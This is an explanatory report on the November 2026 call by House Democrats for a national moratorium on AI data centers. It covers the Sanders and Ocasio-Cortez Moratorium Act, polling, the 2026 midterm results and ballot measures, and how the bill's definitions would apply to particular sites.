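# The November 2026 call by House Democrats for a national moratorium on new AI data centers

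## What was called for on 17 November 2026, and by whom

On 17 November 2026, a group of US House Democrats called on Congress to halt construction of new AI data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. The halt would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The group spoke at a press conference outside the Capitol in Washington, hosted by Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group focused on food, water and climate. Two weeks earlier, voters had given Democrats a landslide majority in the House and control of the Senate, both starting in January 2027, after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue.

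The speakers wanted Congress to pass a bill already before it, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (the Moratorium Act), numbered S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York, had introduced it earlier in the year.

### The speakers and their claims

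*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), a States Newsroom report by Shauneen Miranda that ran in Iowa's Times Republican, identifies four lawmakers who joined the call alongside advocates. Two are sitting members of the House, and two are members-elect, who have won seats but have not yet been sworn in.

The most senior was Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. His title while the party is in the minority is ranking member, and a ranking member usually becomes chair when the majority changes hands. McGovern has backed the Moratorium Act since its introduction in the House. He said it was time for Americans "from across the political spectrum" to demand a nationwide moratorium, and he asked for an immediate change to the status quo. He also criticized the Trump administration, which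 has pushed for more data centers, saying the president and the White House were "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI".

Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke mostly about costs and pollution. She is the top Democrat on the House Appropriations subcommittee that oversees Interior Department funding, and is in line to chair it in the next Congress. She argued that Americans do not want data centers because they raise energy prices, which are already very high in Maine and elsewhere.

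The members-elect were Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, neither of whom can vote in the House until the new Congress convenes in January. Data centers were a large part of Lawrence's campaign in Michigan's 7th District. He co-founded the Sunrise Movement, the climate group best known for promoting the Green New Deal, a plan for rapid decarbonization. E&E News' *Sunrise co-founder bets on data centers in House bid* cited the tracking site Data Center Map, which listed 4,668 data centers operating or in development across the United States, including 79 in Michigan and 12 in the 7th District. Half of the district's 12 were already running. Michigan has 13 congressional districts, so Lawrence's has about twice an even share of the state's sites, although the number is small.

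A local station in McGovern's home state added a few more of his remarks. According to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026), McGovern blamed "big tech oligarchs" for several harms and asked for stronger safeguards against further financial and environmental burdens. Put together, the two sitting members made these claims:

- Data centers drive up what people pay for energy (McGovern and Pingree).
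- They strain the electricity grid (Pingree).
- They pollute water. Pingree spoke of dirtying it, McGovern of poisoning it.
- They dirty the air and damage people's health and quality of life (Pingree).
- The large technology companies are costing people their jobs (McGovern).
- The White House is paying no attention to the dangers of AI (McGovern).

Most of the list concerns the buildings and their effects on the surrounding area. Only the last two items are about AI as a technology, and the one on jobs could also be about the buildings. The bill's stated purpose, by contrast, is to halt construction until a law safeguards the public from AI itself. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, she began with surveillance by immigration authorities and sexually explicit deepfakes. The press conference combined both sets of complaints behind one demand. But a person could accept everything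 Pingree said about power bills and still wonder why an AI safety law should allow building to resume, and someone worried about AI might not care much about Maine's electricity prices.

### Whom they spoke for

Miranda's report describes the speakers as "leading and incoming" House Democrats. McGovern and Pingree hold senior committee posts, but they were not announcing a party position. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was the party's expected choice for speaker if it won the majority. According to NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming*, he had not said before the election whether he would push for a moratorium, although progressives and grassroots activists were pressing him to.

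The text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives lists nine original cosponsors for Ocasio-Cortez's bill, H.R. 9442, including McGovern, so it began with the support of ten of the chamber's 435 members. Pingree was not one of the ten, so her appearance in November shows that the idea had some appeal beyond the original group, though how much is hard to judge from one press conference. Even on the party's left, concern about data centers did not always lead to support for a national moratorium. E&E News reported that Abdul El-Sayed, who was running as a progressive in Michigan's Democratic primary for the Senate, had made data centers a high priority without endorsing a nationwide moratorium.

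Food & Water Watch, which hosted the press conference, had sought a moratorium for longer than most of the politicians. In *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket*, it describes itself as the first national group to have called for a full nationwide moratorium, in October 2025. The day after the press conference, it called on Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to step down because he had pushed a bill to speed up permits. Gladstone (2026), in *Schumer Must Step Down After Pushing Pro-Data Center Permitting Bill*, described that bill as a giveaway to fossil fuel interests and urged the House to reject it.

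McGovern's appeal to people across the political spectrum had some basis. Four days before the press conference, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was urging fellow Senate Republicans to act on several measures, including a moratorium on data centers, before they lost their majority. Hawley was reacting to his party's midterm losses, but he already had a record of criticising AI companies and data center developers. His call was separate from the House Democrats' event, and supporting a moratorium in general does not necessarily mean supporting the Moratorium Act.

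### What an AI data center is, and why it needs so much power

An AI data center is a building or campus of computers used to train or run AI models. Data centers are older than the AI boom; email, bank records and streamed films have depended on them for decades. AI data centers use a different kind of chip. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over and over, and getting an answer means running a calculation with them. Both take an enormous amount of multiplication, so companies buy chips that do many multiplications at once and wire thousands of them together to work as a single machine. A training run can use all of them for weeks or months, and each question users ask the finished model requires more calculation.

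One top-end AI chip draws around a kilowatt of electricity, about as much as a toaster, and may run day and night. A typical server (one computer in the rack) with eight such chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, while an ordinary server might draw half a kilowatt. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* defines a "hyperscale" data center, the class that attracts the most complaints, as one with at least 5,000 servers. That many ordinary servers would need about 2.5 megawatts, while the same number of AI servers would need about 50, not counting cooling.

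A megawatt is a million watts of power, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. For a data center, the figure in megawatts is normally the most power the site can draw at one moment, rather than the amount of electricity it uses over a month or a year. The typical American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average over the year, so a 50-megawatt site running at full capacity uses about as much electricity as 40,000 homes.

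Cooling adds to electricity use because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down or fails. Older data centers mostly blow cold air past the machines, but AI servers produce so much heat in so little space that operators increasingly pump liquid right up to the chips. To get the heat out of the building, operators can use chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use more electricity, or evaporate water, which saves electricity but uses up water. Cutting one often raises the other, which is partly why people tend to complain about power and water together.

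The sites vary widely in size. The state moratorium that Maine's legislature passed in 2026, and the governor vetoed, set the threshold at 20 megawatts. Among the largest sites is the 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe planned for Oracle and OpenAI. That is 60 times Maine's threshold and as much power as about a million homes use. Oracle and OpenAI have another large project, Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, where construction was visible from the air by June 2026 (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Democratic lawmakers discuss possibilities for proposed statewide data center moratorium*).

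*Tell Congress* (2026), a campaign page by the climate group 350.org that cites Consumer Reports, puts the combined demand of US data centers at 80 gigawatts. It says demand will reach 150 gigawatts by 2028 if companies finish the 1,489 projects they were planning or building in July 2026. Those figures imply an average of about 47 megawatts per new project, so most of the projects must be far smaller than Abilene.

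A second national figure looks much lower. Hillary Scholten, a Democratic representative from Michigan, put data centers at about 4.4% of US electricity use in 2023, with a projection of up to 12% by 2028 (Office of Hillary Scholten, *Congresswoman Scholten Introduces Two Data Center Accountability Bills*, 2026). The country uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so 4.4% is an average draw of about 20 gigawatts, a quarter of 350.org's number. Growth since 2023 explains some of the gap but probably not most of it, since 80 gigawatts running continuously would be about a sixth of all US electricity, which is more than the top of the projection for 2028. More likely, 350.org's total describes the most the sites could draw, while Scholten's percentage describes what they actually use. Grid planners need the first measure because the wires and power plants must cope with the highest demand,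 but the second is the better measure of data centers' share of the nation's electricity.

### Moratorium, ban and regulation

A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity, intended to last until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Newsweek describes a data center moratorium as a temporary legal pause on construction, approval or expansion. If a county stops approving new sites, a company that already has its permits can keep building, but a halt to construction can stop that company too. The Moratorium Act is the broader kind. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a temporary prohibition on building new data centers and expanding existing ones.

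Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no planned end, but a moratorium can lead to a ban, as it did in Groton, Connecticut. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, explains in its guidance for local governments that a town or county usually adopts a moratorium to gain time to change its zoning or write other rules. It recommends at least 180 days, so that residents have enough time to learn what is happening and take part. Coweta County, Georgia, adopted a 180-day pause.

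Regulation lets companies build and run data centers under conditions. The two bills that Scholten introduced in July 2026 take this approach. One would have a federal agency survey data center operators every year about their energy and water use, and the other would strengthen federal efficiency standards. Neither would stop construction. A moratorium would, but on its own it doesn't settle how a data center should operate once it is allowed. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* makes this point about the wave of pauses in 2026. Brookings argues that a halt may quiet local opposition for a while, but only works if officials use the time to collect data, make projects more transparent and get lawmakers, companies and residents to work together.

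Under the Moratorium Act, the halt would end only once Congress had regulated AI. Maine's vetoed bill, by contrast, would have expired in November 2027 whatever the legislature did. Supporters can argue that an open-ended halt gives Congress a strong reason to write the rules. But Congress might fail to agree on any, as it often does, and the moratorium would then continue indefinitely and be hard to tell from a ban.

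## How the demand grew from a campaign letter to an election issue

On 8 December 2025, more than 230 groups wrote to Congress asking for a nationwide moratorium on the approval and construction of new data centers. Food & Water Watch, which had made the same demand on its own in October, organized the letter. Signers included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Physicians for Social Responsibility and Progressive Democrats of America. In the excerpt in Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), the groups wanted the halt to last until regulations protected communities, families, health and the environment. They complained about fossil fuel pollution, water use and electricity prices, and mentioned AI only as a cause of the building boom, along with cryptocurrency.

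Democrats in Congress turned the groups down. Two days later, Davidson (2025), in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*, reported that many were worried about data centers but none had called for a complete halt to construction. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the groups should ask for an energy plan that let renewables meet the new demand. Ed Markey of Massachusetts, a longtime champion of progressive climate policy, praised the groups' work but did not endorse their demand. Ron Wyden of Oregon said he would not endorse it yet. Most of the more centrist environmental groups had not signed the letter either. Mitch Jones, Food & Water Watch's policy director, told Davidson that some members of Congress were interested, though he would not name them, and predicted that support would spread from the progressive wing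 across the political spectrum.

### From the Senate bill to the House bill

Less than four months later, on 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, which he announced jointly with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their main argument differed from the one in the campaign letter. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, presented the bill as a pause in AI development and cited the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to stop for at least six months. The sponsors also listed utility prices and environmental damage as problems, but after the safety of AI and the distribution of its profits. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell was the senior Democrat.

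Food & Water Watch organized a second letter on 11 June. More than 520 groups from 48 states signed it, according to the text of Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), whose headline gives slightly lower numbers. The groups narrowed their demand to very large, or "hyperscale", data centers. They also added a sentence about AI's effects on society, including lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. That brought them closer to Sanders's position, though pollution, water and prices still came first. On the same day they launched a national coalition to help state and local campaigns.

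Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill on 24 June with nine cosponsors. The same day, Frank Pallone of New Jersey endorsed a national moratorium at a subcommittee markup (a meeting where members amend and vote on bills) on more modest data center measures. Pallone was the ranking member on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the bill. *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from his office, says he wanted the moratorium to last until there was a way to keep data centers from damaging air and water or raising power bills. He pointed out that Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville, all in his district, had already sought moratoriums.

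Pallone's condition for ending the halt was much closer to the December letter's than to the Moratorium Act's. A law that dealt with power bills and pollution would meet the condition as he stated it that day, even if the law did nothing about the safety of AI models. He was also not among the bill's sponsors two months later. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, listed Ocasio-Cortez and 14 cosponsors at the end of August, all Democrats and together about 3% of the House. Five of the cosponsors had joined since the bill was introduced, including Maxine Waters of California and Kweisi Mfume of Maryland.

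Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported on 1 July that Pallone was the most senior member of Congress handling energy and environmental policy to back a halt. But they wrote that his surprise endorsement was gaining little traction with colleagues and that the approach was still "radioactive". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, told them he had not discussed it with Pallone. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," he said.

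### How opinion turned

The public moved faster than Congress did. The polling firm Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* tracked voters' views on building data centers across the United States:

| Date | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 65% | 14% |
| December 2025 | 45% | 42% |
| April 2026 | about 36% | 53% |

A separate poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, fits this trend. It found 44% in favor and 42% against in September 2025, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). So the first letter reached Congress when the country was about evenly split, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill when a majority probably opposed more building.

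Opposition to a data center within three miles of home also grew, from 28% of Americans in January to half in October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). The level of opposition depends heavily on the question asked. A CNBC poll that month, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found that 63% of the electorate did not want an AI data center nearby and 13% supported one. Three weeks after the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition to a local site at 57%.

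These polls are weaker evidence of support for a national moratorium than they might seem. In a Stockton University poll cited in pollster Alex Lundry's review *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Someone who wants a data center built in another county has no particular reason to support a halt everywhere. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, CNBC found that 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of home and 29% supported one, but nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and only 27% favored a pause.

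A few polls asked about a halt. In Ohio, 71% of residents favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to a Bowling Green State University poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). That is closer to what the Moratorium Act would do, although the Act has no end date. Ohio has more than 200 operating data centers and ranks fifth among the states for projects, so opinion there may not match the country's.

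### The campaign

Candidates in both parties changed their positions on data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said in 2025 that his state would be the global center for Google's AI data centers. In August 2026 he paused data center construction, making Texas the second state to do so, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause an election-time ploy. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also changed his position. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed any moratorium when he began his campaign for governor but supported one by the end, after pressure from his Republican opponent.

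President Trump, by contrast, posted in August that communities should refuse data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor".

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact in the Associated Press report *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026). That would put Democratic spending at roughly $285 million or more. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts spending by Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups on ads against data centers much lower, at $140 million. Both figures could be right if many of the ads only mentioned data centers in passing, but neither article explains the difference.

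### The results on 3 November

By 6 November, with some states still counting, Democrats had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, where 218 is a majority. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, called the result the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Democrats also took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa.

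Data centers were prominent in several of the races that changed hands:

- In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Republican Senator Jon Husted by about five points. Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and attacked him over $2.5 billion that Brown said Husted had given away to out-of-state corporations. According to Lundry, a memo from the Senate Republicans' own campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck.
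- In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Republican Senator Darline Graham with ads about "Data Center Darline". Graham had received $4.5 million from AI interests, one of the largest totals of the campaign.
- In Texas, Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the state's agriculture commissioner post since 1986, said his pledge to fight data centers was critical. Ranchers had told him everywhere he went that they were worried about their water.
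- In New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, a Democrat won a seat that few expected the party to take, and Aronoff saw data centers as part of the reason.

Journalists and winning candidates picked out these cases afterwards. Brown and Andrews campaigned against data centers and won, but many Democrats won in 2026 regardless of which issues they campaigned on.

### The ballot measures

Local ballot measures are a clearer test of voters' views because people were voting only on data centers. Trapnell counted 41 of them in 10 states, and voters chose some form of restriction or ban in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. In Ohio, the cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three other communities approved outright bans.

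Other counts differ a little. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also has 41 measures but two defeats for the restricting side. Lundry, who built a tracker for the measures, counted 47 with one defeat. He and Trapnell agree on 21 for Ohio, so the six extra measures must come from other states. Lundry also gives the vote shares, some of which were still provisional when he published them five days after the election:

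| Place | What people voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | Restricting data centers countywide | 88% for restriction |
| Alhambra, California | Locking in the city's ban | 83% in favor |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings of about 546 acres in total for data centers | About 80% against |
| Grove City, Ohio | Requiring a public vote on big developments | 55% in favor |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Requiring an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects | About 75% against |

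Harwood was the exception, and its measure did not mention data centers. Wording seems to have mattered in general. The restricting side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. It averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all, but only 51% in votes on procedural rules. Residents of Wilmington turned out against their four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

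Seven of the 47 measures were moratoriums or pauses, all in Maine, and the side favoring restrictions averaged 74% of the vote on them. These seven came closest to a vote on the policy in the Moratorium Act, though each applied only to the voters' own town.

The places that held these votes were also not a random sample. A measure usually gets on the ballot because a company has proposed a data center or residents fear that one is coming, and people who have organized against a data center are likely to vote against it. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, while recent midterms have drawn more than 100 million voters. The results are very strong evidence that data center proposals are unpopular in the places that would get them, but much weaker evidence of what the other 99% of voters had in mind when they chose a member of Congress.

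### Did data centers decide votes for Congress?

The best-known argument that AI positions affected the election comes from Newsweek, which had rated every sitting member of Congress on AI policy before the vote. The ratings ran from 1 (AI Skeptic) to 5 (AI Booster) and drew on voting records and public statements about safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. The day after the election, Newsweek checked the scores of the incumbents who had lost. Thirteen of the 15 defeated House Republicans on its list were boosters, as were two of the five defeated Republican senators. The article gives the Senate share as 60 percent, but two of five is 40 percent. Reaching 60 percent requires adding Graham, whom Newsweek singled out for receiving donations from AI boosters.

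The analysis's main flaw is that it doesn't compare the Republicans who lost with those who kept their seats. Newsweek's ratings put the average Republican in Congress at 3.64 on data centers, on the booster side, and the average Democrat at 1.97. When voters turn against Republicans for any reason, then, most of the losers will be people who favored data centers. To show that the issue hurt them, Newsweek would have needed to report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters, ideally in equally competitive districts, but it gave no such figure. If 87% of them were also boosters, the finding would not show that supporting data centers hurt the losers.

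The sample was also early and small. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024, so 259 seats would be a net gain of 44, and a list of 15 defeated incumbents can cover only part of that. The scores are a little ambiguous because the article describes the losers as AI boosters, but four of the five areas in the scorecard don't directly concern data centers and show little difference between the parties. Eight days later, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) summarized the same analysis in Newsweek as showing that the strongest supporters of data center development were the most likely to lose, which is a stronger claim than the published numbers support.

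Energy prices are the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from the effect of data centers. A voter angry about an electric bill might have blamed data centers, Trump, the utility or all of them, and would probably have voted for the Democrat in each case. Lundry thinks data centers mattered mainly as a visible part of the cost of living that people could vote against, when they had no way to vote down grocery prices. That seems plausible, but it means that removing data centers from the campaign might have changed few votes, since the bills would still have been high.

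Surveys of voters give very different answers depending on how they put the question:

- NBC News's exit poll asked how much of a factor AI and data centers were in people's vote for Congress. For 23% they were crucial and for another 33% a major factor, 56% in all. But 90% gave one of those answers for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living and 74% for the war in Iran.
- In the AP Voter Poll, about one voter in four called AI data centers crucial. This was the largest of the surveys, with about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).
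- TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationally in late October, and OpenAI paid for the work. Asked for the single most important issue in their vote, 3% named data centers, which came 14th of 15.

The NBC question lets people choose as many issues as they like, so nearly every issue gets a high number. TrueDot's question allows only one answer, so it doesn't count issues that affect people's votes but aren't their top concern. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low number, but an NBC poll in October also found that 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason.

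TrueDot also ran an experiment, which Lundry describes. It randomly split its sample in half and asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote; 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, yes or no, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% of all respondents reported an influence. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, the 24-point gap is far too big to be chance. NBC's 56% is probably somewhat inflated for the same reason, but a third of voters would still be a lot for an issue that hardly existed in 2024.

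Voters influenced by the issue did not necessarily switch parties, however. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one (62%, according to Lundry), but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. CBS and NBC both put overall opposition at 76%. The networks have shared a single exit poll in past elections, so the matching numbers may come from the same interviews.

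In a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Voters who prefer the party's position on this issue may still vote for it for other reasons.

Reason argues that data centers did matter, but it cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats found it hard to stand out. Another possibility is that campaigns spend most on ads in close races, where their candidates would have had smaller margins anyway.

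Data centers probably helped Democrats on balance, and a small effect can decide a close race. Brown's five-point margin in Ohio would disappear if 2.5% of voters switched sides. Nobody has shown that data centers changed that many votes, and they can hardly account for a landslide on this scale by themselves.

When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. The sponsors of the Moratorium Act had put harms from AI ahead of electricity bills.

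Many of the winners have promised to act. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, looked at 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions, according to ABC News. Twelve of the 34 support a ban or a moratorium.

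## Which facilities and which work the bill would stop

The Moratorium Act's full title describes a halt to "the construction of new data centers", and most people who discuss the bill use similar words. But the halt in section 3 leaves out some very large data centers, which fall outside the bill's definition. At sites that meet the definition, it covers upgrades to data centers that are already running and half-finished projects as well as new ones.

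The Senate and House versions are the same on these points. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's note to its clients, calls the two bills identical, and section 3 of the House text that Ocasio-Cortez posted matches the Senate text word for word. Both bills list Elon Musk's net worth "as of the date of introduction" as $826.6 billion, although they were introduced three months apart.

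### What counts as an AI data center

Under section 3(a), a site can count as an AI data center in either of two ways:

- The use test: the site is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- The power test: the site has a maximum rated capacity or a peak load above 20 megawatts, and its design or equipment allows it either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid.

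The use test has no minimum size, which summaries of the bill often miss, including some by lawyers. Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a halt for data centers with a power demand of 20 megawatts or more. A company with a 12-megawatt AI site could wrongly conclude that the bill would not affect it. The same summary leaves out the conditions on racks and cooling, so it also wrongly suggests that the bill covers large conventional data centers.

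The bill does not define "at scale", which could refer to the number of chips, the electricity they use, the size of the models or the number of people using them. The bill also does not define "artificial intelligence models". In ordinary usage, the term includes a bank's fraud detector and a streaming service's recommendation system, which may handle millions of requests a day. By contrast, California's 2025 law on frontier AI models applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

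The power test is much clearer. Its 20-megawatt threshold applies to the whole site, including cooling. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), estimates that computing equipment accounts for roughly half of a data center's electricity demand and that cooling typically accounts for another 40%. In those proportions, a site would cross the threshold with just over 10 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1,000 eight-chip AI servers at 10 kilowatts each. A new site with efficient cooling could fit perhaps 1,500 before reaching the threshold. A site with a high enough power rating would be covered even if it ran below capacity.

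A rack is a cabinet that holds servers. Two of those AI servers are enough to bring a rack to 20 kilowatts, and so are about 40 ordinary servers at half a kilowatt each, if an operator fills a tall rack with them. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that the definition is too broad, because business and cloud data centers also have such racks and AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. The objection is sound for the power test, which does not depend on what the computers are for. Read literally, the test requires only that a site be able to supply one such rack. But the workload figure is a poor guide to how many conventional sites would meet the test, because many of them use racks that draw far less than 20 kilowatts.

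A data center meets the cooling condition only if liquid reaches individual pieces of hardware or the hardware sits in the liquid. A data center that only uses chilled water to cool the air in its halls does not meet it.

### Adding up connected sites

For the power test, the bill combines the buildings and equipment on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected", as long as the same company owns or operates them. A developer therefore could not avoid the test by splitting a campus into 19-megawatt data centers. Companies under common control count as one, so putting each building in its own subsidiary would not work either.

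The number of tenants at a site does not matter either. In a colocation data center, the owner rents space, equipment or services to other organizations. Thirty tenants using a megawatt each would make a 30-megawatt site, and the whole building would meet the power test if it had liquid cooling or a powerful enough rack. It is less clear how the bill would treat a tenant who wants to install better servers, because the definition combines property that one company owns or operates, and the tenant's servers may belong to the tenant alone.

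"Otherwise connected" is also vague. Two halls that share a private substation probably qualify. Read literally, the phrase could also include data centers many miles apart that AI companies link with fiber-optic cable to train one model. A court might well limit it to neighboring sites, since "contiguous" and "adjacent" both mean next to each other.

### Which work would have to stop

From the day it became law, the Act would ban starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it.

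The word "proceed" means the bill would stop projects already under way, with no exception for a company that has its permits, has signed its contracts or has poured the foundations. Some other moratoriums protect earlier approvals. CoStar, a real estate data company, reports that a Georgia bill would stop counties and cities from issuing permits until March 2027 but exempt approvals from before July 2026. Oldham County, Kentucky, removed an exemption for earlier applications from its own moratorium, and according to Troutman, a developer that had already applied to build a 100-megawatt facility gave up on building there. The Moratorium Act would go further and stop construction too. It could affect any of the 1,489 projects that 350.org counted in July 2026, provided the project met the definition and was still unfinished.

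Data centers already in use could stay open. Their owners could keep training models and answering users' questions, and they could install new software because the definition covers only physical things. They could not upgrade the site, and the bill does not define "upgrading". Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is a repair in ordinary English, but manufacturers stop making old parts, so the replacement is often a better chip, which might count as an upgrade. The bill also has no exception for upgrades that its supporters would probably welcome, such as quieter fans or a cooling system that uses less water.

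Power plants raise a similar problem. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis in which dedicated power plants would supply a quarter of planned data center capacity without using the utility's grid. If the data center's owner also owns the plant next door, the plant is arguably part of the data center's equipment, and work on it would have to stop. If an unrelated company owns and runs the plant, the bill would not treat the two as one facility, and construction of the plant could continue while work on the data center is halted.

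Accounts of the bill differ on how much work it would stop. Times Republican and NewsRadio 560 WHYN mentioned only new data centers when describing the November call. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez adds the "expansion" of existing ones, which sounds narrower than upgrading, while AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* refers to "new construction or updates", which sounds broader. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, describes a halt to "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", which leaves out existing sites. That summary is probably the source of some of the confusion, because the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted the sentence as the text of the bill. If the bill became law, courts would apply its actual wording, which includes "existing".

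### Five examples

Applying the definition to particular sites shows which words matter most:

| Site | Would the halt apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 MW web-hosting site with air cooling and 8-kilowatt racks | No, unless it also runs AI models at scale | Its racks and cooling |
| A 12 MW university cluster that trains AI models | Unclear | The meaning of "at scale" |
| A half-built 200 MW AI campus | Yes | "Proceed" |
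| A running 100 MW AI site that replaces its chips with newer ones | Probably | The meaning of "upgrading" |
| Two adjoining 11 MW liquid-cooled halls with one owner | Yes | Their combined 22 MW |

The web host uses three times as much power as the threshold, but it does not meet the power test because it has neither powerful racks nor liquid cooling. Under the bill, it could even double in size. This is awkward for anyone who supports the bill because of electricity prices, since the grid has to supply 60 megawatts whatever the computers are doing. However, adding a liquid-cooled hall would make the site an AI data center under the bill, and the halt on new ones would probably prevent the conversion. The site could also meet the use test if customers ran popular chatbots on the host's machines.

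The university's cluster is too small to meet the power test, so whether the bill covers it depends on the meaning of "at scale" in the use test. If half its electricity goes to computing, the cluster can power nearly 5,000 AI chips. That is a lot for a university, but the cluster would draw only 1% as much power as the planned campus in Abilene. One argument for covering it is that the use test would add very little if it applied only above 20 megawatts, where almost every AI site already meets the power test. This suggests that the use test covers some smaller sites, though not necessarily this one. Even if the bill did cover the cluster, the university could keep training models on its existing machines, but it couldn't add more or replace them with better ones.

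The use test may not cover the half-built campus, because it applies to sites that "are used" for AI and nobody is using the campus for AI yet. The power test avoids this problem because it also covers what a site is "designed" to do, and a 200-megawatt AI campus will almost certainly have liquid cooling or racks above 20 kilowatts. The developer of a smaller AI site under construction, at 15 megawatts for example, could argue that it fell outside both tests. A court would probably reject that argument, because the bill halts construction of "new" AI data centers and no new data center is in use before it opens.

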